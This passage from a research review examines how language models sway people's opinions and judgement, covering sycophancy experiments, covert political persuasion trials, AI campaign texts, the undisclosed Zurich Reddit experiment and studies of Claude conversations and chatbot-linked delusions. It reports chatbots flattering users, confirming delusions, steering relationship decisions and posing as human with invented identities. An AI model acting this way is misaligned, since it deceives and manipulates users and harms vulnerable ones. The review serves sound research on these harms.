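| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | +0.10 |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 | +0.21 |
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 | −0.11 |

The researchers told GPT-4o to write the default version as a historian and teacher, without asking for any political slant. The default version still had about half the effect of the deliberately liberal one. Since all the summaries were accurate, the difference must come from emphasis and wording.

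The default effect is small, at 0.14 standard deviations. Shu and colleagues describe the change from 3.47 to 3.57 as a shift from a moderate stance towards a somewhat liberal one, but both figures are about halfway between the two. When the researchers analysed liberals, moderates and conservatives separately, the effect was not statistically significant in any group. This makes the overall result less secure but doesn't refute it, because each group gives a less precise estimate than the full sample. The liberal version did move all three groups.

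The comparison with Wikipedia doesn't show which text was slanted, since Wikipedia may have a slant of its own. The experiment also covered only two events, both protests. GPT-4o tended to give a liberal framing to a wide range of similar events, including race riots and protests against unions, but the researchers did not test how those summaries affected readers.

In Karell, Shu and colleagues (2025), *Generating the Past*, people who read AI summaries of historical events scored higher on knowledge tests than people who read Wikipedia articles or experts' blog posts. A reader could therefore learn more facts from an AI summary while also picking up a slant.

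### What agreement does to people in a quarrel

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user. Training a model on user approval encourages sycophancy if users rate agreeable replies more highly.

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from an internet forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose posts whose writers were in the wrong according to the forum's readers, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of them.

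The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, participants imagined themselves in such a quarrel and read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In the third, 800 participants recalled a real quarrel and discussed it for eight turns with a chatbot that either took their side or did not. All participants rated how right they thought they were and how willing they were to make amends, for example by apologising. The table shows the difference in ratings, on scales from 1 to 7, between those who received agreement and those who received disapproval.

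| Experiment | Feeling in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, varying how human the reply sounded | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined quarrel, varying whether the reply seemed to come from a person or an AI | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real quarrel | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smallest for real quarrels, perhaps because people already knew the details and had made up their minds. In letters to the other person in the quarrel, 75% of participants apologised or admitted fault after a disapproving reply from the model, compared with 50% after an agreeable one.

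Participants rated the quality of the agreeable replies 9 to 15% higher, trusted the source more and were 13% more willing to return to it. They often described the agreeable models as objective or fair. They trusted replies less when they thought an AI rather than a person had written them, but the replies influenced them about as much either way.

### Agreement compared with neutrality

These experiments had no neutral comparison, so they can't show how much of the effect came from agreement. The results would look the same if the agreeable chatbot left people as sure of themselves as before and the disapproving one made them less sure. Cheng and colleagues tried out neutral replies, but readers often took them as approval.

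Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), a team that included Cheng and her co-author Lee, compared sycophantic and more neutral chatbots in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They made the neutral chatbot by having a language model rewrite each reply to remove approving language. In an experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with the sycophantic chatbot did not make people blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral one. In a separate three-week study, people who talked to the sycophantic chatbot felt more certain of their views than people whose chatbot challenged them, but not clearly more certain than people with the neutral one. This is not an exact replication, because the researchers asked different questions, but it suggests that much of the original effect came from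 criticism making people less sure rather than agreement making them surer.

A smaller experiment suggests the same. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), 200 people discussed three policy questions with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, ranging from one told to put accuracy before agreement to one told to agree even if that meant sacrificing accuracy. The version did not significantly affect how often people changed their opinions. People who talked to the accuracy-first version were more likely to lose confidence than those who talked to the unmodified model, and they found their version less respectful. However, with only about 50 people per version, the experiment could have missed moderate effects.

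If an ordinary chatbot is already sycophantic, the main harm may be that users miss the criticism an honest adviser would give. On one test in Naveed and Fain's study, the unmodified model agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time, compared with 54.8% for the version told to be accurate.

An agreeable assistant can also mislead people by choosing examples that fit what they already believe. Suppose someone suspects that a hidden rule allows only even numbers, and the assistant keeps offering even numbers that the rule allows. Each looks like confirmation, but a rule that allows any number would allow them too. The person becomes more confident without getting closer to the truth. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reports an experiment in which 557 participants tried to discover a rule. An unmodified chatbot raised confidence and hindered discovery about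 as much as one told to confirm people's guesses.

In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 3,285 people on four political topics. They found that sycophantic conversations made people's views more extreme and more certain. This effect might help a campaign stir up its supporters, but not win over opponents.

### Borrowed words

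Chatbots also seem to change how people talk. ChatGPT used to overuse words such as "delve" and "meticulous", and *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (2026) summarises evidence that this habit came from training on human approval. These words soon became more common in print, but possibly only because people pasted in text from a model. Unscripted speech is better evidence that people have adopted the words themselves.

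In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024, since extended to April 2026), Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues looked for words ChatGPT favours in 824,634 podcast episodes of unscripted conversation. They estimated how common each word would have been without ChatGPT by combining other words whose use had followed the same pattern before its release. In science and technology podcasts, the share of episodes containing "delve" was 44% above this estimate 13 to 18 months after the release. Of the 36 words ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common, though the increase was statistically clear for only 13.

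The researchers also had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two words for the same thing, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, participants described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's words 58% of the time and the alternatives 23% of the time. Only 15 people had noticed the chatbot's choice of words.

This is good evidence that chatbots can influence people without their knowledge, but weak evidence that chatbots change people's beliefs. Someone who starts saying "mug" has not changed their mind and has no reason to resist the word. People also pick up words from those they disagree with. "Delve" expresses no opinion, unlike "death tax", which is what some opponents of inheritance tax call it.

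People can also stop using a word they picked up from a language model. In a sample of podcasts on all subjects, use of "delve" later fell to 35% below the level expected without ChatGPT. Part of the reason may be that OpenAI's newer models remove the word from text they edit, and so use it less than people do. Yakura and colleagues suggest that speakers also began to avoid the word once it became known as a sign of AI writing. "Meticulous" and "showcase" stayed more common than before.

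### Small effects and frequent contact

Converting the results to a 0–100 scale makes them easier to compare with results from open persuasion, though the questions differed. In the Levers study, a chatbot that argued openly moved opinions by an average of 9.4 points.

| Influence | Compared with | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Biased writing suggestions, on opinions | Writing without help | about 12 points |
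| GPT-4o's default summaries, on opinions | Wikipedia | 2.5 points |
| Agreeable chatbot, on feeling in the right in a real quarrel | Disapproving chatbot | 17 points |
| Agreeable chatbot, on willingness to make amends | Disapproving chatbot | 8 points |

The smallest effect is probably the best guide to how much a single everyday encounter with a language model influences someone, because it is the only one in the table that compares a model's normal output with something people would otherwise have read. The larger effects came from an assistant that researchers had deliberately biased and from a comparison with a chatbot that criticised its users.

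This kind of influence could still matter because people encounter it so often and have little reason to resist it. Email programs and word processors now suggest text as people type, and someone who asks for a summary does not expect it to persuade them. However, lack of resistance may not explain much of the effect, since people who were warned about the writing assistant shifted their views just as much.

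AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias*, a press release about the summaries experiment, calls the effects "modest" but suggests that they could compound for people who often use chatbots for facts. The experiments on suggestions and summaries cannot test this hypothesis because they measured opinions after a single session.

Whether small effects add up depends on how quickly they fade. If every contact moves a person by d points, and a share r of the total shift survives until the next contact, the shift eventually levels off at

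total shift = d / (1 − r)

At 2.5 points per summary, the total shift would reach 5 points if half of it survived from one summary to the next, and 25 points if 90% did. These totals may be too high, because later summaries with the same slant would contain less new information for the reader. Nobody has measured the surviving fraction, r, for summaries or writing suggestions.

Studies of repeated contact with AI give mixed results. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged 300 times whether a group of faces looked more sad or more happy, and saw a biased AI's answer each time. Their judgements became more biased, but this happened within one session and concerned faces, not beliefs. Kalla's eight-week test of hidden political persuasion found almost no change in opinions.

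In the three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues, people had 12 conversations about personal problems. Those who used the sycophantic chatbot felt increasingly understood by it, but did not become more certain of their views over time. They were less satisfied with their social lives than people who used the neutral chatbot (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), and had a weaker preference for advice from friends and family over advice from the chatbot. These averages could hide severe effects on a few people, such as the reported cases in which a chatbot's constant agreement reinforced a user's delusions.

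## Field experiments and real campaigns

Researchers who pay people to talk to a persuasive chatbot avoid the hardest part of a campaign, getting anyone to listen. In ordinary use, people choose what to discuss and when to stop. A field experiment that Kalla posted on 26 November 2026 tested how much a chatbot can influence people under these conditions.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

Kalla randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a custom-built chatbot that covertly argued against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them afterwards had a single conversation that was openly meant to persuade them.

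Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The one open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points.

Many people changed their minds about the policy after a single open conversation, and the survey detected the change. This makes the small covert effect more informative, because it can't be dismissed as a sign that hardly anyone changes their mind about this policy or that the survey was too crude to measure such changes.

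The trial was also large enough to rule out a big covert effect. If the groups were equal in size, chance alone could make two of them differ by about 0.09 standard deviations. The true covert effect could therefore be zero, or it could be as high as 0.12, a third of the effect of the open conversation. (Adjusting for people's earlier answers would narrow this range.)

The covert chatbot could argue only when the policy came up, so its average effect depends on how often that happened. If covert argument worked exactly as well as open argument and never wore off, an average of 0.034 would mean that only about one user in eleven had received it. If most users did discuss the policy, covert argument must have been far weaker than open argument, perhaps because a few remarks in a conversation about something else don't make a full argument. Bringing the policy up more often would help an operator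 a lot if the average was low because discussion was rare, but little if the arguments were weak.

Fading probably also lowered the covert result. An argument in the second week had six weeks to wear off, while the open conversation came at the end. In the Levers study, about 40% of the effect remained after a month, so fading could plausibly explain a twofold or threefold difference, but not a tenfold one.

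### What another operator might do

Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an open argument about politics. The trial supports this well for an operator who waits for one political subject to come up, but less well for operators in general, since it tested only one policy and one chatbot.

A hostile operator could prepare arguments on twenty subjects instead of one, or choose subjects that users already bring up. People often ask chatbots what to buy, for example, and in the ebook experiment by Salvi and colleagues, chatbots instructed to persuade steered most customers to a sponsored book. The operator could also make the chatbot raise the subject itself, though users might find this irritating and leave. Or it could slant factual answers without arguing, and focus on people who ask about candidates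 in the week before an election.

In one respect, though, persuasion was easier in the trial than it would be in real life. Kalla's chatbot argued against whatever each person believed, so everyone could move toward the view it argued for. A real operator would push all its users in one direction, and those who already agreed could move little further. If half of them agreed and the other half moved by 1 point, overall opinion would shift by half a point. Fox News moved the vote by about that much in the towns it reached, so such an effect could matter if it were real, although a vote is harder to change than an opinion on a policy.

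Few organisations could attempt this on a large scale. A campaign would have to build a chatbot that millions of people liked enough to use for everyday tasks, or persuade an AI company to alter its own.

### The cost of reaching voters

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) argued in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* that researchers were measuring only half of the problem, because survey experiments measure whether voters accept a message but not whether they receive it. The distinction comes from the political scientist John Zaller, who treated receiving a message as the first step of persuasion and accepting or rejecting it as the second.

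To measure acceptance, Chen and colleagues ran two experiments. In one, 5,198 people either watched an unrelated video, watched a teacher explain for three minutes why illegal immigrants should qualify for lower university fees, or discussed this policy with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The chatbot raised support by 0.36 points on a five-point scale and the teacher by 0.35. Five weeks later, the effects were 0.21 and 0.20 points. It made no difference whether the chatbot said it was a human or an AI. In the other experiment, described earlier, a Claude model did no better than campaign advertisements.

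Chen and colleagues then added the cost of reaching people. In its simplest form, the calculation is

cost per persuaded voter = cost per person reached / share of those reached who are persuaded

Persuading one voter costs an estimated $48 to $74 with a chatbot, compared with $100 with traditional methods. The chatbot and the teacher each raised support for the immigration policy by about 13 percentage points. At that rate, $48 to $74 per persuaded voter is roughly $6 to $10 per participant. A model can write a few hundred words for a tiny fraction of this, so most of the money presumably goes toward getting people's attention.

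Newer models have improved the second step. In the 2026 comparison by Chen and colleagues, chatbots had about 1.5 times the effect of the immigration advertisement. If starting a conversation still costs the same, the price per persuaded voter falls to between $32 and $49.

Even at a low average price, a campaign may not be able to buy as many conversations as it wants. The 2025 paper warns that traditional methods are much easier to scale up. A campaign can pay a television station to show its advertisement to a million more people, but to have a million more conversations it needs that many people to answer, and those most willing to talk to a political chatbot have probably done so already. Simon likewise says that being persuasive is easier than getting attention.

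### Campaign texts in the 2026 midterms

CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes campaigns in the American midterm elections of November 2026 that used language models to hold text-message conversations with voters. The chatbot from one supplier, Convos.ai, discusses only the speeches, press releases and website that the campaign provides. The chatbot sends the first text, and the voter can reply, ignore it or opt out. At Vector Political, a Democratic firm, a second bot checks each answer for errors before it is sent.

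Vector Political said it had sent over 3 million texts, which led to over 35,000 conversations, or about 1.2%. The campaign of Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, had about 400 conversations from 23,000 texts, or 1.7%.

Nobody has published an experiment on whether these conversations changed votes, but paid studies allow a rough estimate. According to Vanguard, about one in 25 participants in the American election experiment changed their voting intention, and a third of the persuasive effect remained after a month.

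| Step | Rate | People left |
|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | – | 3,000,000 |
| Conversations | about 1.2% of texts | 35,000 |
| Changed voting intention | 1 in 25 | 1,400 |
| Still changed a month later | 1 in 3 | about 470 |

This comes to one lasting change for every 6,400 texts. On the same assumptions, Parsi's 400 conversations would have gained him about five votes.

The most doubtful assumption is that one in 25 people who answered would switch. That rate comes from paid participants who talked to a chatbot arguing against their own candidate. Someone who answers a campaign's text without payment may well support the candidate already, in which case they can't be switched. If only three in ten people who replied to Vector's texts were opponents, the estimate would fall from 470 to about 140. Undecided voters might be easier to move than opponents, which would raise the estimate again.

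The estimate also assumes that a text conversation persuades as well as one in the study, but it might persuade less or more. Vector Political trained its chatbot in deep canvassing, a method of long, sympathetic listening that did worse in the Levers study than a plain instruction to persuade. However, the firm said that 10% to 20% of people who reply stay for at least an hour, compared with the six minutes typical in the American experiment. These people might change their views more, or they might stay because they are lonely, bored or already enthusiastic.

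The estimate in the last row of the table assumes that every conversation took place about a month before the vote and that changes in voting intention fade as fast as the average shift on the study's scale. More of the effect would remain on election day if the conversations took place in the final week, and less if they took place in the summer. The estimate also assumes that the texts turned nobody against the candidate and that people voted as they said they would.

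Each voter who switches sides changes the margin by two votes, so 470 of them would change it by 940. In a single race with 300,000 votes, that would be 0.3 percentage points. But Vector's conversations were spread across several campaigns, so the effect on any one of them would have been smaller. Earlier field experiments on contact by human campaigners suggest a figure lower than 470. Kalla and Broockman calculated from them that such contact persuades 1 voter in 800. If AI conversations persuade voters at the same rate, 35,000 of them would yield 44 votes.

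All these figures depend heavily on the reply rate. Vector had to send about 86 texts to get one conversation. A model that was twice as persuasive would double the number of switches, but so would a reply rate of 2.4%.

Campaigns may also value the conversations as a source of information about voters. Convos.ai scores each voter from 0 (despises the candidate) to 100 (ready to work for the campaign), and the campaign can use the scores to decide whom to contact again. Parsi's team received every transcript, and he phoned people the system had rated as strongly opposed to him. Most campaigns would presumably call their supporters instead, so a chatbot could help them get supporters to vote without changing anyone's opinion of the candidate.

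A campaign could learn much more by texting a randomly chosen half of its list and then comparing turnout and voting intentions between the two halves.

### What voters' own chatbots told them

Campaigns have noticed that voters who ask a chatbot about an election are already paying attention. Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) describes how campaigns try to influence the answers. Run for Something, a liberal-leaning organisation that supports new candidates, built a system to track what chatbots write about them, which was often very little. When people asked about the board of a transit district near Denver, chatbots did not recognise it as a real elected office. One candidate for the board got profiles for himself and his opponents on Ballotpedia, an election information site, so that the site would list the race and chatbots could find it.

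Filling such a gap helps voters, and in this case the candidate helped his opponents too. But a campaign could supply one-sided material the same way. Tim Chambers, a political consultant, told Marketplace that candidates need to appear on Wikipedia, on Reddit and in Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages that developers use to train models. A voter who would distrust a campaign's leaflet might accept the same claim from a chatbot.

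ChatGPT does not seem to have promoted any candidate during the midterms. CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have* (2026) reports an audit by Princeton researchers, who recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with close Senate races. A browser extension sent the same political questions from each user's own account, both with and without ChatGPT's memory of the user. Before the election, ChatGPT named a preferred candidate in only 2 of 576 answers to people who stated a priority and asked whom to vote for. With memory on, its answers leaned slightly towards the user's own politics. Such a slant would mostly strengthen what people already believed, whereas Kalla's covert chatbot did the reverse.

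About a week after the election, the researchers repeated the audit with 167 users. This time ChatGPT named a better match in 34 of 616 answers, most often a Democrat. Before the vote, 78% of its answers to such questions had cited the official voting-information source that OpenAI built into it, and afterwards none did. OpenAI may have relaxed its election safeguards, but the researchers had also changed their questions to ask whom people should have voted for, and a model may treat a question about the past as less sensitive. Since the researchers wrote the questions, the audit doesn't show how often voters asked for advice or whether they followed it.

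### AI advertisements and foreign operations

CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the US midterm elections* reports that the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found close to 300 advertisements made with AI by the last weekend before the 2026 US midterm elections. Sponsors, mostly Republican, had spent over $187 million promoting them, compared with about $50,000 in 2024. One showed Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic candidate in Michigan, laughing at cards that read "Celebrate 9/11". Another showed James Talarico, a Democrat in Texas, defacing a Bible with a crayon.

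Both men won, and the Democrats won nationally by a wide margin, but this doesn't show that the advertisements failed. Without the Bible video, Talarico might have won by more, or by less if the video angered voters and turned them against his opponent. Comparing races with and without AI advertisements wouldn't show whether they worked either. Campaigns tend to spend most where they expect a close result or fear losing, so the advertisements could be more common in losing campaigns even if every one of them gained votes.

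It is also unclear how much AI contributed. The $187 million is what sponsors paid to show the advertisements, and without AI they would probably have spent most of it on other advertisements. To measure AI's contribution, researchers could randomly show people either an AI-made advertisement or whatever the campaign would have run instead, but they would need a great many people. Even with 34,000 people, Coppock and colleagues could not distinguish the effect of ordinary advertisements on voting intentions from chance.

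Foreign operations had trouble finding an audience. CNA reports that three China-linked groups of accounts on X got most of their attention from within their own circles. Doppelgänger, a Russian state-backed operation, used more than 50 fake accounts and over 1,000 bots to spread more than 150,000 posts aimed at the United States, Israel and France at once. An Iran-linked operation published about 100 articles under invented names, but most were about relations between Iran and the United States, not the midterms. American intelligence agencies judged foreign efforts to be minimal overall. Some may remain undiscovered, since successful covert operations are hard to find.

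Tadepalli argues that if every campaign and intelligence agency now has access to superhuman persuasion, its effects should be visible in the real world, and he finds no evidence of them. He thinks this is because AI systems can win a debate but can't make people listen. The lack of visible effects is strong evidence against effects as large as those in surveys, because somebody would have noticed if one side could move the whole electorate by ten points. But it tells us very little about whether there is an effect of half a point. DellaVigna and Kaplan could detect an effect of that size from Fox News only by comparing towns with and without the channel, and researchers can't make a similar comparison for AI tools.

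Polls that predicted the result don't rule out AI influence, because they would have included anyone AI had already persuaded. Election results also don't measure other kinds of harm. Saifuddin Ahmed, a communication researcher in Singapore, told CNA that fakes make it easier for people to dismiss real evidence as invented. He said he worries more about this slow loss of trust than about changed votes.

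### The Reddit experiment

On the Reddit forum r/changemyview, which has 3.8 million members, people post an opinion and invite others to challenge it, so persuaders don't have to compete for their attention. If a comment changes their view, they can award it a "delta". Researchers from the University of Zurich secretly ran an experiment on the forum from November 2024 to March 2025.

*How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) describes the method. The researchers used 34 accounts posing as ordinary members to post more than 1,500 comments written by language models. Some comments were based only on the post. For others, one model first guessed the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts, and another used these guesses to tailor its reply. A third set came from a version of GPT-4o trained on comments that had earned deltas. For every post, the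 system drafted sixteen replies and a model compared them in a knockout contest. The winning reply appeared after a random delay.

Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* reports that the accounts also posed as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The forum's rules banned bots and undisclosed AI comments. The researchers told the moderators about the experiment only after it had finished, and the moderators told the members in April 2025.

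Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action, and the lead researcher received a formal warning. The team replied that a university ethics committee had approved the work, and that its benefits, such as helping forums defend themselves against malicious bots, substantially outweighed its risks. Their draft paper is no longer public. (The experiment is usually called discontinued, but the researchers had already collected their data.)

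Reddit allowed the moderators to release the comments, and Jaidka and Ahmed classified 1,532 of them by the tactics they contained.

| Feature | Share of comments |
|---|---|
| Disagreed with the poster or corrected them | 93.3% |
| Appealed to outside sources, such as laws or reports | 74.8% |
| Agreed with the poster on something | 72.6% |
| Appealed to personal experience | 64.7% |
| Referred to a group identity, such as religion or age | 46.1% |
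| Claimed an identity for the commenter | 42.9% |

Compared with human counterarguments on the forum, the AI comments disagreed more sharply and relied more on authority and outside sources. Many combined disagreement with a concession, which is a normal way to argue. The appeals to personal experience were false, since a language model has none to report, and readers can't check a stranger's story the way they can look up a law. Unlike the chatbots in most survey experiments, the accounts therefore gained some of their credibility from lies about who was speaking.

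Jaidka and Ahmed also found features that might encourage hasty judgement, such as a vivid example in place of typical cases, which appeared in 43.8% of comments. They counted how often such features occurred but did not test how readers responded, so their results don't show whether a vivid example made a comment more or less persuasive.

The experiment was closer to real life than a paid survey, because its subjects were using the forum for their own reasons and didn't know they were in a study. Public totals ranged from 6 to 12 deltas per account, but these totals need a comparison, since people on this forum often change their minds after talking to humans. The released comments don't show which model wrote each one or whether it used personal information. Other researchers therefore can't make a fair comparison, tell whether the tailored replies did better than the rest, or check the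 results in the withdrawn draft.

Even a reliable count of deltas would be hard to apply elsewhere, because people who post on r/changemyview, unlike most voters, have volunteered to hear the other side. A delta is also partly a public courtesy, and people can award one for a small concession. It doesn't record whether the poster still held the new view a week later, or would have changed their mind if they had known that the trauma counsellor who answered them was fictitious.

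## Chat records and case reports of strong influence

Trials that measure average effects can miss harm that is severe but rare. If a chatbot triggered a delusion in one user in 100,000, a trial the size of Kalla's, with 3,160 people, would have about a 3% chance of including one such person. If that person's answers moved the full length of a 100-point scale, the average would move by only 0.03 points.

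To find rare cases, researchers have to search a very large number of conversations or start from people who have already come to harm. Both methods turn up influence much stronger than anything in the trials, but neither has a comparison group.

### A search of 1.5 million conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1,499,397 randomly chosen conversations with the chatbot Claude from between 12 and 19 December 2025. Both lead authors worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The researchers looked for conversations that could lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgements that were not really their own, or act against their values.

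To protect users' privacy, language models rather than people read the conversations. A small Claude model discarded those unlikely to be relevant, such as requests for help with code, leaving 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the potential for each kind of distortion as none, mild, moderate or severe. When it rated the potential as moderate or severe, it also looked for signs that the distortion had happened, such as a user saying they regretted sending a message Claude had written.

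| What Claude might distort | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 1,300 conversations | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 2,100 | none found |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

Anthropic also reports that mild potential was far more common, occurring in 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations for each kind. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

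Claude distorted beliefs mostly by agreeing with users and seldom by inventing things. In some severe cases, users suspected that relatives or government agencies were following them, and Claude answered with words such as "CONFIRMED". The users then made larger claims. In other conversations, Claude called a user's partner toxic and told the user to leave, or wrote out full romantic messages and specified how many hours to wait before sending them.

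Some users appeared to act on what they had come to believe by ending relationships, confronting people or preparing public announcements. Most of them still held the belief when the conversation ended. Users who sent messages that Claude had drafted were more likely to regret it, and some wrote that the message hadn't sounded like them.

### How users rated these conversations

Sharma and colleagues applied the same ratings to more than 500,000 conversations that Claude's users had given a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a larger share of thumbs up than the average conversation. So did those in which users seemed to have adopted a false belief, but those in which users had acted against their values got a smaller share.

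The last result is nearly true by definition, because the user expressing regret was one of the main signs of a distorted action. The result on false beliefs is more informative. People who adopt a false belief don't know it is false, so a developer can't tell from their approval that something has gone wrong.

It is harder to say whether users liked the distortion itself, because someone who trusts Claude may both hand over more decisions to it and rate it more highly. Sharma and colleagues also tested a model that scores replies during training, using 360 artificial prompts written to tempt Claude into taking over a user's judgement. Choosing the replies that this model scored highest didn't much change how often Claude took over, so training of this kind neither strongly encouraged the behaviour nor corrected it.

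Among conversations where users left feedback, potential distortion became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Claude may have changed, users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or different people may have started leaving feedback.

### What a classifier cannot know

The classifier processed one conversation at a time, with no other information about the person. If a woman writes that her partner is abusive, and Claude agrees and advises her to leave, the text doesn't show whether he is abusive, whether she had already decided to go, or whether friends had told her the same thing. It also can't show what she would have done without Claude.

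The rating scales make this problem worse. A severe rating for beliefs depends on what Claude wrote, such as confirming a delusion, but a severe rating for values or actions depends mainly on how much the user delegated. Someone who asks for advice about everything and gets good advice could therefore receive a severe rating. Some people who addressed Claude as "Master" may have been playing a role. The classifier also flagged users who made Claude call *them* master, the reverse of what it was meant to find.

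To check Opus's ratings, one person rated 50 conversations on the same seven scales. Opus gave the same rating 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. This shows that it roughly follows human judgement, but 50 conversations are too few to confirm a rate of 1 in 1,300. If Opus wrongly gave a severe rating for beliefs to just one in 150 of the 110,233 conversations it read, about 730 of the roughly 1,140 it rated as having severe potential for distorting beliefs would be false alarms.

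The method can also miss cases. In a test, the small screening model discarded about 12% of the conversations with moderate or severe potential, and people who regret following Claude's advice may never return to tell it so. Sharma and colleagues therefore think they undercounted actual distortions, which is plausible but depends on how many false alarms there were. In a later account of the same tool, Anthropic (2026) warned that a badly worded question can lead the tool to sort conversations into misleading categories, and that such errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the conversations.

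### Delusions during heavy chatbot use

A delusion is a false belief held firmly despite clear evidence against it. Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality, often with delusions or hallucinations. In 2023 the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard suggested that chatbots could worsen delusions in people prone to psychosis, and doctors and journalists have since described many cases of what the press calls "AI psychosis". According to the review *The Parallel Consultation*, "AI psychosis" is not an established diagnosis, and the reports can suggest how chatbots might worsen psychosis but can't show that they do.

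Three cases published in 2026 show why the cause is hard to identify:

- Aquilina (2026), in *Digital Echo Chambers*, describes a 13-year-old girl who heard the voices of ancestors and politicians. Over three months she had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot, whose replies suggested that she had supernatural powers. But she had also had a cold for a week, with a slight fever and no sleep at all.
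- Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, report on a man in his 30s whose chatbot supported his delusions and contradicted medical advice. As the title indicates, they attribute the episode itself to substance use.
- Palaniyappan and Krishnadas (2026), in *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure*, describe a 19-year-old man who believed that online media were sending him coded messages about a mission. He was already in treatment for psychosis when he began to spend most evenings alone with a chatbot.

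A larger collection of cases is not always better evidence. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* (2026) lists 35 cases, but case 21 is a letter from experts and case 22 is a review of other research, so neither describes a patient.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analyses full chat logs from 19 people who felt that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. Such logs are valuable because general collections of chats don't cover the long conversations of vulnerable users well, according to *DelusionEval* (2026). The researchers recruited people through a survey about harm and a support group, then left out logs that showed no delusions, so the logs can show how a delusion develops in conversation, but not how many heavy users develop one. Some participants had also told their stories to journalists, and many gave interviews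 for a separate study, so the same person can appear in several sources that look independent.

Studies of health records don't rely on this kind of recruitment. In *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use*, Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard searched the records of nearly 54,000 Danish psychiatric patients. *AI and mental health* (Petrova, 2026) reports that they found 181 notes about chatbot use by 126 patients. For 38 of these patients, the notes were compatible with harm from the chatbots. Eleven of the 38 had delusions that got worse, and other notes described self-harm or eating disorders.

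That is about one patient in 1,400. The true figure could be higher, because staff would record chatbot use only if they happened to hear of it, and many probably never asked. It could also be lower, because a note that a patient got worse while using a chatbot gives only a clinician's impression of the cause. Aarhus University's *New research* reports that such notes became more common over time. Harm may have increased, but the rise could also mean that more patients used chatbots or more staff had read about the danger. Fortune (2026) also counts 32 cases in the records in which a chatbot eased loneliness.

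### Cause, reinforcement or symptom

A chatbot could cause psychosis in someone who would otherwise have stayed well, or it could reinforce delusions that started without it. Heavy use could instead be a symptom of mania, because people in a manic state sleep little and talk a lot, and chatbots are available at any hour.

The best evidence that chatbots cause psychosis would come from people who had never been ill before. One American report describes such a person, a 26-year-old woman who became agitated, with racing thoughts and speech, after long conversations with a chatbot. But psychosis often begins in young adulthood, and many young adults now use chatbots, so some first episodes will follow heavy chatbot use by coincidence.

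There is better evidence that chatbots reinforce delusions, because the chat logs contain the replies that endorsed them. Tong, Gong and Yao (2026), in *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, propose a feedback loop in which a user voices a suspicion, the chatbot agrees, and the user returns with a stronger version. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, similarly suggest that a model's flattery and invented facts do the most harm to users who are already vulnerable. The escalating conversations in the Claude study fit this account, as do experiments in which sycophantic chatbots made people more certain of their views. But a delusion can also grow without anyone's agreement, and the logs don't show how it would have developed without a chatbot.

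The 19-year-old's case best fits the explanation that heavy use is a symptom of mental illness, since his illness came first. His chatbot may still have made it worse. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (2026), which covers 119 articles, reports that people who are dependent on chatbots have more symptoms of mental illness. All three explanations predict this correlation.

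Cases where someone stops using the chatbot and nothing else changes would help clarify its role in the illness. But treatment often starts at about the same time, so when the person recovers, it's unclear whether stopping or the treatment helped. The chatbot's role matters for prevention because a less agreeable chatbot would prevent illnesses that agreement causes and might shorten those it reinforces, but would do little for people whose heavy use is only a symptom.

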